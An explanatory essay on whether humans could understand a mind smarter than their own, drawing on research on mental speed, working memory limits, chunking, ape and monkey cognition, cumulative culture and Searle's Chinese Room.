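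An AI need not have the human pattern of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "strange" if it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They point out that language models can beat the average person on IQ tests without necessarily having the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in humans. A machine's IQ therefore does not establish that it has passed some general level that people have not reached.

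If they are right, a single threshold of general intelligence makes little sense, unless it means something all-or-nothing, like Turing completeness. There could still be a threshold for understanding a particular concept, but it would be a minimum level of each ability the concept requires rather than a point on one scale. A mind far better than ours at most things could fall below one of these minimums and fail to understand an idea that people find easy. To look for such a threshold, psychologists would have to measure particular abilities, such as how many related things a person can keep in mind at once, because an overall IQ score does not reveal them.

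## What experiments show about mental speed, working memory and reasoning

People who reason well also tend to react quickly. In one common experiment, lights come on in random order and participants press the button that matches each one. Those with higher intelligence scores press it slightly sooner on average. If they reason better because their brains are faster, extra time might close most of the gap between poor and good reasoners. Egan could then hope that extra time would do the same for a person trying to follow a smarter mind.

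### Are better reasoners just faster?

The link between speed and intelligence is well established. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed fifty years of research on it, covering 172 studies and 53,542 participants. Reaction time on a single task usually has a modest correlation with intelligence, between −0.2 and −0.3. The correlation is negative because a shorter reaction time means greater speed. With a correlation of this size, the quicker of two people picked at random has the higher intelligence score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

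Speed could help people reason because what someone holds in working memory fades within seconds, so a faster thinker can combine two results before losing the first. But speed and reasoning could be just as correlated if speed did nothing for reasoning. Good health in childhood or well-insulated nerve fibers might improve both, and people who reason well may also be better at keeping their attention on a dull speed test.

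*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) also reports that reaction time predicts death better than high blood pressure, obesity or resting heart rate does, and that only smoking predicts it better. Slow reactions are unlikely to cause these deaths, so reaction time is probably a sign of how well the brain and body are working in general.

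To find out whether mental speed affects reasoning, researchers have to change speed and see whether reasoning changes too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018) by giving people nicotine through the skin. Each participant took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, without knowing which was which. The researchers measured speed by having participants memorize a few items and then say whether a new item was among them. They also recorded the P3, a brain wave that peaks about a third of a second or more after someone sees something relevant to the task. Nicotine shortened reaction times and made the P3 arrive sooner, but it had no reliable effect on intelligence scores. Schubert and colleagues suggest that some structural property of the brain affects both speed and intelligence, which would explain why the two are correlated.

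The experiment was small, however. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference summary of the same work, reports that 47 people took part and gives a p-value of 0.078 for the intelligence scores. This means that if nicotine had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent before they claim an effect, so the result fell just short.

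Even if speed does cause intelligence, the expected change was small. If nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and the effect of speed on intelligence explained the whole of a 0.25 correlation, intelligence would rise by a little over one IQ point, too little to detect reliably with 47 people. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong effect of speed, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

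Practice is another way to change speed. Schirner and colleagues cite evidence that people who train on speed tasks get faster at those tasks without improving on others. Working memory training has mostly had similarly narrow effects. In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that practice on a demanding memory task raised people's scores on reasoning tests, but most later studies with stricter comparison groups found little or no such gain. These results are hard to interpret because practice may teach someone the tricks of one task without changing their underlying speed or memory.

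### Taking longer over hard problems

Schirner and colleagues also found a case in which people with higher scores were slower. They used data on 1,176 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study. The participants had taken a 24-question test with no time limit, in which the questions get progressively harder. Each question shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the person has to work out the rule and choose the right piece.

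On simple speed tests, people with higher intelligence scores were faster, as usual, but on the pattern test they took longer to reach correct answers. The test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers may have been slower only because they reached harder questions. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared response times question by question. High scorers gave correct answers faster on the first eight questions and more slowly on the other sixteen.

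Researchers suggest that a hard question breaks into smaller ones, and that a person has to remember the early results and delay deciding until they have the later ones. To see how brains might differ in this, the researchers built computer models of 650 participants' brains, fitted to each person's scans, and connected each model to a small simulated circuit that chose between two options. When activity across a model was less synchronized, the circuit decided sooner and made more mistakes.

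The models show that such a trade-off between speed and accuracy is possible, but there is little evidence for it from real brains. The average connection strength in a person's scan was almost uncorrelated with general intelligence (0.02) and only weakly correlated with time taken on the pattern test (0.13). The result for single questions is also uncertain because it counts only correct answers, and some correct answers on a multiple-choice test are guesses. A low scorer who gets one of the hardest questions right may well have guessed quickly, which would make high scorers look slow by comparison.

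The lack of a time limit matters more for the question of thresholds. Low scorers could spend as long as they liked on the hard questions, and they still got them wrong. If they had been thinking the same way as the high scorers, only more slowly, they should have taken longer to reach the same answers. Perhaps, though, they gave up too soon and an extra hour would have helped.

### Ten bits per second

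Most of this research compares people with each other. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates mental speed in absolute terms, at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words, or about ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of new information, and the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce around 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. This is also about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions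 can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

The limit does not seem to be how fast people can move their fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion took in the cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. By contrast, Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Nobody knows why so little of this information affects what people do.

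The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The estimate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. Wu, Dufford and colleagues found a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second in a laboratory task that required people to select and prioritize information (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, 2016).

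The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks, and those are the tasks that matter for understanding a proof.

A more serious problem here is that the figure does not measure thinking. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on connecting brains to computers, describes it as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and chooses one of 32 legal moves has removed at most 5 bits of uncertainty, or about 0.004 bits per second, even though she may have thought harder in that time than the typist did all day.

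The figure is more useful as a limit on how fast people can take things in. Deutsch imagined aliens with an idea that fills a terabyte. A person would need about 25,000 years to absorb it at 10 bits per second, and more than 5,000 years even at 45, the top of the range for reading. A notebook would not help, because its owner would still have to read it. Deutsch can reply that implants would help, but without them Egan's patient human would need thousands of years.

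Zheng and Meister also stress that conscious thought seems to follow one strand at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all at once would have an enormous advantage. A Turing machine also does one thing at a time, so working this way slows a thinker down but does not by itself make any problem unsolvable. A limit on how much fits into one step of thought could matter more.

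### How many variables fit in one step

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Later researchers, including Nelson Cowan, put the number closer to four when people can't group the items or repeat them under their breath. But holding four items in mind is easier than reasoning about how they affect each other. To measure this kind of reasoning, the psychologist Graeme Halford uses relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together to make one step of reasoning. "Ann is taller than Beth" relates two things. A proportion such as 2/3 = 6/9 relates four, because each number depends on the other three. According to the University of Queensland (1998), Halford said that people can generally recognize relations between at most four variables in parallel.

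In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this limit using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. In an invented example with the same structure, a gardener measures how many extra centimeters her seedlings grow with fertilizer.

| Watering | Soil | Extra growth in sun | Extra growth in shade |
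|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Clay | 6 | 2 |
| Daily | Sand | 5 | 4 |
| Weekly | Clay | 3 | 1 |
| Weekly | Sand | 7 | 2 |

With two variables, fertilizer and light, the first row is enough to show that fertilizer helps more in sun than in shade. Soil adds a third variable. With daily watering, the advantage of sun over shade is greater in clay than in sand. This is still manageable, though most readers will want to look at the numbers again.

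With watering as a fourth variable, the question becomes whether daily watering, compared with weekly watering, increases the amount by which clay, compared with sand, increases the amount by which sun, compared with shade, increases the benefit of fertilizer. The question is grammatical and uses only familiar words, but it is very hard to hold in mind and check against the table. A fifth variable, such as two varieties of seed, would add four more rows to the table and another comparison to the question.

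*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics saw graphs of interactions between two to five made-up variables and had to complete sentences describing them. The participants were used to reading this kind of data, but the problems were unfamiliar, so they could not rely on groupings they already knew. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four. With five variables, the participants did no better than chance. Some said afterwards that they "kept losing information".

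This does not look like a shortage of speed. If five variables only needed more steps than four, the academics should have taken longer but still got many answers right. Their failure is more like that of the eight-state machine when brackets are nested nine deep, although people's performance declines before it breaks down, whereas the machine works perfectly up to its limit. Some participants may have given up. According to the University of Queensland (2005), Halford's team has also described how people under this kind of load switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves something out. People who do this may feel they have considered everything.

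The gardener's question is easy to answer with pencil and paper. The advantage of sun over shade in the four rows is 4, 1, 2 and 5. That advantage is therefore 3 larger in clay than in sand with daily watering, and 3 smaller with weekly watering. The difference between 3 and −3 is 6, so the answer is yes. This took seven subtractions, each involving only two numbers. With five variables it would take fifteen. A person needs to think about everything at once only when trying to see the whole relation in one go. Anyone who can subtract can work out the answer, although they may not understand what it means.

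### How experts get around the limit

The gardener can improve on subtraction by calling the advantage of sun over shade the "sun bonus" and getting used to thinking of it as a single thing. She can then say that the sun bonus is bigger in clay when she waters daily and bigger in sand when she waters weekly. This describes the same four-variable relation, and most people can follow it without writing anything down.

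The sun bonus is a chunk, which is a group of items learned as one unit that takes up one place in working memory. Chunks are common in everyday life. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as one step.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student for about twenty months to repeat back random digits. At first he could repeat about seven, and by the end nearly eighty. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, so that he remembered 3492 as a fast time for a mile. But when the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. He had learned many useful groups of digits, but the number of groups he could hold in working memory at once seems to have stayed the same.

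Expert chess players have a similar advantage. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, they can put most of the pieces back where they were, while beginners can replace only a few. If the pieces are placed at random, the experts lose nearly all of their advantage because the board no longer contains groups of pieces they recognize.

Chunks also change how people decide. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research into human expertise to describe how an experienced firefighter may recognize a fire as a typical garage fire and know at once what to look for and what to do. A novice has to reason through the options and often does badly because he does not know which details matter. High scorers may have been faster on the easy pattern questions partly because they recognized the rules and did not have to work them out.

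To build useful units, people need regular patterns to learn and clear feedback on their mistakes, as well as time with the subject. The same paper contrasts weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who may never find out and whose judgment improves much less with experience. So a learner "given enough time" also needs someone or something that can tell her when she is wrong. The mathematician in the original example had a patient teacher, but most people working at the edge of their field can't expect to have one.

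### Does chunking remove the limit or move it?

In principle, a small working memory can handle very large structures. If each chunk can contain four others, a person holding four things in mind can think about 16 basic items with two levels of chunks, and more than a million with ten. A mathematician who uses the word "function" does something like this, since the word stands for ideas that took her years to learn.

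But a chunk hides what is inside it. While the gardener thinks about the sun bonus, she can't see whether it is 4 because fertilizer works very well in sun or because it barely works in shade. To find out, she has to unpack the chunk and handle more variables again. Chunking does no harm if the details inside one chunk rarely affect the details inside another. For example, an engineer can treat an engine as one unit when she designs the rest of a car. Chunking works badly when every detail affects every other, because any grouping hides something that matters.

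Some relations may therefore have no useful chunks. A person can still work out any rule that depends on a fixed number of yes-or-no variables by using steps that each take at most two values, as computer chips do. But the intermediate results may mean nothing to the person who writes them down. In the extreme case, a rule with 20 yes-or-no variables and no pattern at all is a list of about a million cases, which a patient person could look up but could not learn to see as one idea.

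A smarter mind would gain nothing by trying to see such a list as one idea either, because the list has no pattern. In a harder, intermediate case, a relation among twelve variables has a real pattern, but only a mind that can consider all twelve together can see it. That mind might find a good set of chunks and teach them to people, as the name "sun bonus" helped with the gardener's table. People would then understand something they could never have discovered. Or the pattern might not break into parts that fit into human working memory, and people could only calculate with it, without understanding it.

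Deutsch's argument works only if every hard step can be divided into easier ones. The gardener's subtractions suggest that he is right about reaching a correct answer, at least for steps like hers. He is right about understanding why the answer is correct only if good chunks always exist, and neither Halford's experiment nor the research on experts shows that they do.

### Looking for a concept nobody can grasp

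Differences in ability between people seem to involve more than speed. Low scorers failed hard questions when given unlimited time, and in Halford's experiment even experienced academics failed at problems with five variables. But a limit on unaided reasoning about an unfamiliar problem does not show that there are concepts no human can ever grasp. Halford and his colleagues deliberately chose problems that people had not had a chance to learn, and they tested only thirty people. If one person in a thousand could handle five variables at once, a sample of that size would probably not have included one.

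A larger experiment would not solve this problem, because experiments can test only the descriptions that somebody has already thought of. If psychologists tested everyone alive and nobody could handle five variables, that would be excellent evidence about human working memory. It would not show that a concept with five interacting parts is beyond us, because somebody might still find a way to describe it that requires only three at a time, as happened with the seedlings.

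As evidence, the mathematician's year of failure has the same weakness. It shows that the explanations she heard did not work for her, but her teacher could still try different chunks.

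## Whether humans differ from other apes in kind or in amount

Researchers can test apes on concepts that apes seem to lack, but they can't test people on a concept that no person has ever had. The evolution of humans from earlier apes is also the only known case of minds gaining many concepts that their closest living relatives lack.

Deutsch, Bostrom and McGinn interpret the step from other apes to humans differently. Deutsch places his jump to universality somewhere in this step and expects no further jump of that sort. Bostrom sees the step as part of a continuum of intelligence that extends past humans. McGinn would say that humans have different limits from apes. Knowing what changed helps in choosing between these views. Humans may have gained a new kind of thinking, or more of the kind apes already had, or they may have become better at passing on what they learned.

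### Relations between relations

Small children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The animals and their homes look nothing alike, so the children must be comparing one relation with another. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that only humans can do this. They accept that other animals learn about relations they can perceive, but predict that no other animal will find an analogy between relations that look different, or explain what it sees by something it cannot see, such as a force or another animal's beliefs.

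Some animals seem to prove them wrong. In one common test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed the test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed it with larger groups of objects. Penn and his co-authors reply that an animal can pass by picking the group that looks about as varied as the one it was shown. This is the kind of chunking the gardener used, because the animal replaces a relation with a single quantity and no longer needs to know what the relation was.

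In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues gave two baboons and two people a version of the task with 16 icons in each group, either all alike or all different. All four learned it. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The shortcut of judging how varied the icons are would produce this result. Identical icons have no variety, however many there are, but cutting 16 different icons to two reduces the variety from 4 bits to 1, which is easier to mistake for none.

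The result shows that two baboons probably took a shortcut, but other animals may not. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" are better at comparing relations, and children under four often need a word for the relation too. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) therefore asks whether the gap comes from symbols that people learn from outside. In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, Suddendorf (2008) thinks the gap looks sharp because every species between us and the other apes has died out. Penn and his co-authors also believe that evolution crossed the gap in small steps, so their claim is about living species.

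### Patterns as programs

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, propose that humans store patterns as short mental programs made of symbols. Suppose a light visits the eight corners of an octagon in a zigzag. A person can remember "cross over, move along one, and repeat" instead of eight separate positions. One program can also contain another, so two squares are a repetition of a repetition. When the researchers showed people sequences of eight corners, the length of the shortest program predicted how well they remembered each sequence. With irregular sequences, people made mistakes more than half the time. Preschool children and Amazonian adults with little schooling also did better when the sequence had a pattern.

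If other primates have no such programs, a regularity that only a program can capture should not help them. Dehaene's team tested this by showing people and 20 baboons six four-sided shapes, one of which had a corner out of place. People found the odd one much more easily among squares or rectangles than among irregular shapes. The baboons did no better with squares, even after long training. A standard image-recognition network with no symbols predicted their errors well. Macaques needed thousands of trials to learn to repeat just four locations, and they did no better when the locations followed one another around a circle.

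van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2023) looked for a simpler ingredient of symbols. Someone who learns that a picture goes with a sound usually expects the picture on hearing the sound. In macaques' brains, the researchers found signs of surprise at a wrong pairing only when its two parts came in the order the animals had learned, and not when that order was reversed.

These differences are large, but they concern monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 20 million years ago. Chimpanzees are much closer relatives, and Dehaene and colleagues say researchers need to test them before drawing a firmer conclusion.

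### More memory and more neurons

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think humans differ from other apes in the amount of information capacity they have. They define information capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time, which includes both speed and memory. They point out that researchers have proposed grammar, analogy, imitation and the understanding of other minds as the one ability that makes humans special, and that these proposals cannot all be right. Humans also do better than other apes on tasks that need none of these abilities.

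Animals can learn to find food under whichever of three objects is the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get this right 90 percent of the time, and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. In a game of finding matching cards, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people managed twelve. The gap is narrower on some tasks. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember where five briefly flashed numerals had been about as well as people could. With six numerals, they scored 65 percent, against 80 percent for people.

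Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that tests of special abilities are misleading because they also require memory. But special abilities can affect tests of memory and learning speed too. Someone who stores a zigzag as a short program will appear to have a bigger memory than a monkey, even if both can hold the same number of items in working memory. A child who already has the idea of an odd one out will appear to learn faster. So the same scores could come from greater capacity or from a better way of using it.

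Counts of brain cells give some independent support for a difference in amount. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in a small sample. Her team found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's planning and reasoning. Estimates for the cortex of other great apes run from about 6 to 9 billion. An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as ours, but fewer than 6 billion are in its cortex. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

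But the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain the difference. In 2014 another team, using a different method, estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion of them. And if humans have only about twice as many as chimpanzees, we still need to explain why the gap in mathematical ability is so much larger.

### Teaching monkeys to nest brackets

Some linguists have proposed that only humans are capable of recursion, which means putting a structure inside another of the same type, as in nested brackets. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) tested this claim with three rhesus monkeys, 50 American children aged three to five, 10 American students and 37 adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia.

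Everyone learned to touch four brackets on a screen or on cards in the order { ( ) }, and then in the order { [ ] }. The researchers then showed them the four inner brackets together for the first time and rewarded any order. Someone who had learned the two lists as nested pairs should produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. Someone who had learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones should produce crossed orders, such as ( [ ) ], as often as nested ones. Guessing would give a nested order about 8 percent of the time.

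The students produced nested orders on 93 percent of trials, the Tsimane' on 63 percent, the children on 43 percent and the monkeys on 26 percent. The monkeys produced 47 nested orders and 50 crossed ones, so they had probably learned only which brackets come early. They also needed far more training. A student could move on after getting 7 of 10 trials right, but two of the monkeys had to get 70 percent right in two consecutive sessions of 200 trials.

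After the monkeys learned two more lists, nested orders outnumbered crossed ones by 49 to 19 on another new set. The proportion of nested orders stayed at about 25 percent, but crossed orders became much rarer. Two monkeys now clearly preferred nesting, while the third usually completed one pair before starting the other. According to a statistical model, one monkey, Beyoncé, was more likely to be using a nested strategy than about three-quarters of the children were.

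A monkey might produce nested orders without understanding nesting. *Birds, primates, and spoken language origins* describes baboons that had learned only pairs of symbols. When they saw the first symbols of two pairs, they tended to choose the partner of the more recent one and then the partner of the other. This order looks nested, but the baboons may have produced it only because the more recent symbol was fresher in memory. *Recursive sequence generation in crows* raises a similar objection to the monkey study, that the animals may have combined what they knew about positions with what they knew about pairs.

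Ferrigno and colleagues had tried to rule this out by giving the monkeys 30 sets of brackets they had never seen. The monkeys produced nested orders 135 times and crossed ones 109 times, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Most of the difference came from one monkey, Beyoncé, and the other two produced both orders about equally often.

Depth is a bigger problem, because a finite automaton with only a few states can check brackets nested two deep. Success at that depth therefore cannot show that an animal has a rule that works at every depth. People also struggle with deeper nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed." *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) found that adults learned crossed sequences more easily than nested ones, so nesting is not simply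 what human minds do best.

The monkey experiment is therefore weak evidence of recursion, but it counts against the idea that no amount of training could get a monkey to prefer a nested order. *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, a 2025 study, reports patterns within patterns in the calls of a great ape. But an animal can make nested sounds without having learned a nested rule, just as a spider can spin a regular web without knowing geometry.

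### What people inherit

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives individual brains less credit, arguing in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) also credits this sharing rather than inborn brainpower. The process is called cumulative culture because each generation adds to what it inherits.

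Henrich often uses the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later made their own but probably left out steps that remove a substance which destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. The only survivor of their party at the creek stayed alive by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers' brains were as good as anyone's, but they had not inherited the method for preparing nardoo.

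If culture explains most of the difference, young children should perform much like apes except in the skills they need to learn from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans got 59 percent. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes got 33 to 36 percent.

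This is good evidence that human children do not start with an advantage in every kind of problem. The social result is less clear because the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. The children were also very young. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do whatever a child can until the child is about three, so a difference in capacity might appear only later.

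Access to human culture is also not enough for an ape. One project trained a child and a bonobo from the age of three months to use the same symbol keyboard. Over nine months of testing, starting when they were about two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed near 1.15. The bonobo could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, but he had trouble when a sentence asked him to fetch two things. Memory is a plausible candidate for what he lacked and the child had.

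Archaeology suggests that culture can add a lot to human abilities once the brain is ready. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, a 2026 study, compares rows of marks left by early hunter-gatherers in Europe with the first forms of writing in Mesopotamia. It estimates that both required about the same information capacity. Writing appeared more than 30,000 years after the marks, and there is little sign that human brains improved in that time.

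### How a small increase can make a large difference

A gradual increase in capacity can also produce a threshold. Suppose a simple learner sees rows of letters such as ABBA, CDDC and EFFE, but remembers only the last three letters. By the time the fourth letter arrives, the learner has lost the first, so it can never discover that the two match. Seeing a million rows would not help, and neither would running it faster. A learner that remembers four letters can find the rule after a few rows. If there are ten possible letters, and the last always differs from the one before it, the learner with three places will guess the last letter correctly one time in nine, while the learner with four can get it right every time.

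Cantlon and Piantadosi make this point with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence itself, so the model can only memorize it. Patterns become worth finding only when the model's memory holds more than four or five items. That number depends on which basic operations the model starts with, so it may be different for brains. But it is close to the size of human working memory, and children also understand relations better as they become able to combine more items.

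They also cite a theorem about computers. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as the length *n* of its input increases, it can recognize only the patterns that a finite automaton can. That is very little memory, since log(log *n*) in base 2 is 4 for an input of 65,536 symbols. More memory can therefore change what kinds of problem a machine can solve. But the theorem applies to memory that grows with the input, so it does not give a threshold for a brain of fixed size.

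Culture can have a threshold too. Suppose 100 people know a technique, and each teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After twenty generations, about 12 people know it, and it will probably soon be lost. If each teaches it to an average of 1.1 people instead, about 670 know it. A slight improvement in learning could therefore let a group accumulate knowledge it would otherwise keep losing, even if the improvement were too small to notice in a single lesson.

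So human and ape brains could differ in amount rather than in kind and still differ sharply in what they can learn. The same reasoning suggests why having twice as many neurons could increase mathematical ability far more than twofold.

### What each explanation predicts about minds above ours

If humans differ from apes because they can combine symbols into programs of any length, a smarter mind may differ from ours only in writing longer programs. People could then work through those programs on paper, much as Deutsch expects. But a change in kind that happened once could happen again. A baboon that treats a square like any other shape shows no sign of noticing what it lacks, and people might not notice if they were missing a kind of representation either.

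If the difference is one of capacity, there could be more thresholds above us. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. A mind that could consider twelve variables together might see patterns that nobody has seen. This makes Vinge's comparison with a dog more plausible, but people can write things down, which dogs and apes cannot. The learner with three places in memory could find the rule in ABBA if it wrote down the first letter and looked back at it. The increase from three items to four may also have been unusually important, because it let us see nesting at all, while an increase from four to five might only let us see more nesting.

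If culture made the difference, the next large step may not need a more capable individual mind. The copied digital minds that Egan's critics describe could pull far ahead of human society by sharing what they learned, even if each was no cleverer than a person. People might be unable to keep up with everything these minds learned but still be able to learn any particular part of it. The mathematician would then have reason to be hopeful, since she learned most of her mathematics from other people and could not have discovered it alone.

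## Whether simulating a smarter mind would amount to understanding it

If the smarter mind is a program, the mathematician could work through a copy of it herself with pencil and paper instead of relying on its explanations. Egan, Aaronson and Deutsch each use a form of the universality argument, which implies that she could do this given enough time and paper. She would reach every conclusion the smarter mind reaches, including the proof, but she might understand none of it.

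### The man in the room

Searle published the best-known version of this problem in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how he imagined himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back symbols that, unknown to him, are good answers, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer understands a language merely by running a program, because the computer has nothing that he lacked in the room.

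A reader of Egan's interview used the same story against him. The reader argued that if a person had billions of years to work through a superintelligence's program step by step, any understanding would still belong to the room, not to the person.

Turing had already described a real case in 1948, a "paper machine" that played chess. It was a list of instructions in plain English for a person to follow. That person did not need to know the rules of chess, or even that the strings they wrote down were chess moves. In a 1961 Russian story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small sums and passing the results to their neighbors. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The story depends on none of them having understood the sentence.

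Many philosophers reply to Searle that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Others say that running the program creates a new mind, separate from the man. The philosopher David Cole points out that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, the answer will not be Searle's height. Both replies may be good defenses of machine understanding, but they do not help Egan, because his claim is about the man and both accept that the man does not understand Chinese.

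Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block say that his head would then contain two people. If so, it matters little whether the program is on paper or in the brain. By the same reasoning, an implant that ran the smarter mind's program alongside the mathematician's own thoughts would put a second person in her head. She would understand the proof only if the implant's work combined with the rest of her thinking.

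A better reply is that a person can do more than follow rules. Someone working Turing's paper machine could look for patterns, which Searle's man never does. She might notice that the strings name squares on a grid, draw the grid, and work out how each piece moves. She could then set up new positions, guess the program's move, and run the program to see if she was right. In time she might replace pages of instructions with a short description, such as "it takes the most valuable piece it can." Chinese would be harder to understand this way, because nothing in the room connects the symbols with what they refer to, but understanding a mathematical proof depends less on the outside world.

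This reply is sound, but it changes the argument. Universality guarantees only that she can run the program, not that she will find patterns in what it does or that those patterns will be simple enough for her. The objection therefore defeats the argument from computers but doesn't refute Egan's conclusion, since he expected the aliens to tell us what they knew and not that we would simulate them.

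### Thirty-two million years

A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 simple operations a second. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to do as many. The 1,400 students would need about 23,000 years. Everyone alive could finish in about 35 hours if the work divided perfectly. If each person made one mistake in a million steps, the result would contain about a billion mistakes.

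The mathematician could use a computer instead, as Deutsch would recommend. That would remove the delay, but the objection would remain, because running a program doesn't make a person understand the proof it produces. She also differs from Aaronson's historian, who follows a sped-up human in slow motion. Each thought the historian follows means something to her, whereas a single operation in a program may mean nothing to the person carrying it out by hand.

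A puzzle about pigeons shows how much calculating can differ from understanding. Can fifteen pigeons fit into ten holes with no more than one in each? Each pigeon could go into any of the ten holes, so there are 10^15 arrangements. Someone who tried one a second would need 32 million years to find that none of them works. A child can see at once that the pigeons won't fit, because there are more pigeons than holes. The child also knows the answer for sixteen pigeons, but checking every arrangement would take another 320 million years.

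Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses a larger version of this puzzle. He reports that the standard search programs of the time would keep trying arrangements without finding the reason none can work. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of such programs need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person who ran one of these programs by hand would get the right answer but could easily miss the reason.

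### When "possible in principle" stops being about people

Computability theory covers whether a machine can ever reach an answer, and computational complexity theory covers how the time and memory it needs grow with the size of the problem. If a method takes *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps, or under three hours at one step a second. If it takes 2^*n* steps, the same problem takes about 40 billion trillion years. Both methods eventually reach an answer, so the problem is computable either way. Aaronson compares such gaps to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

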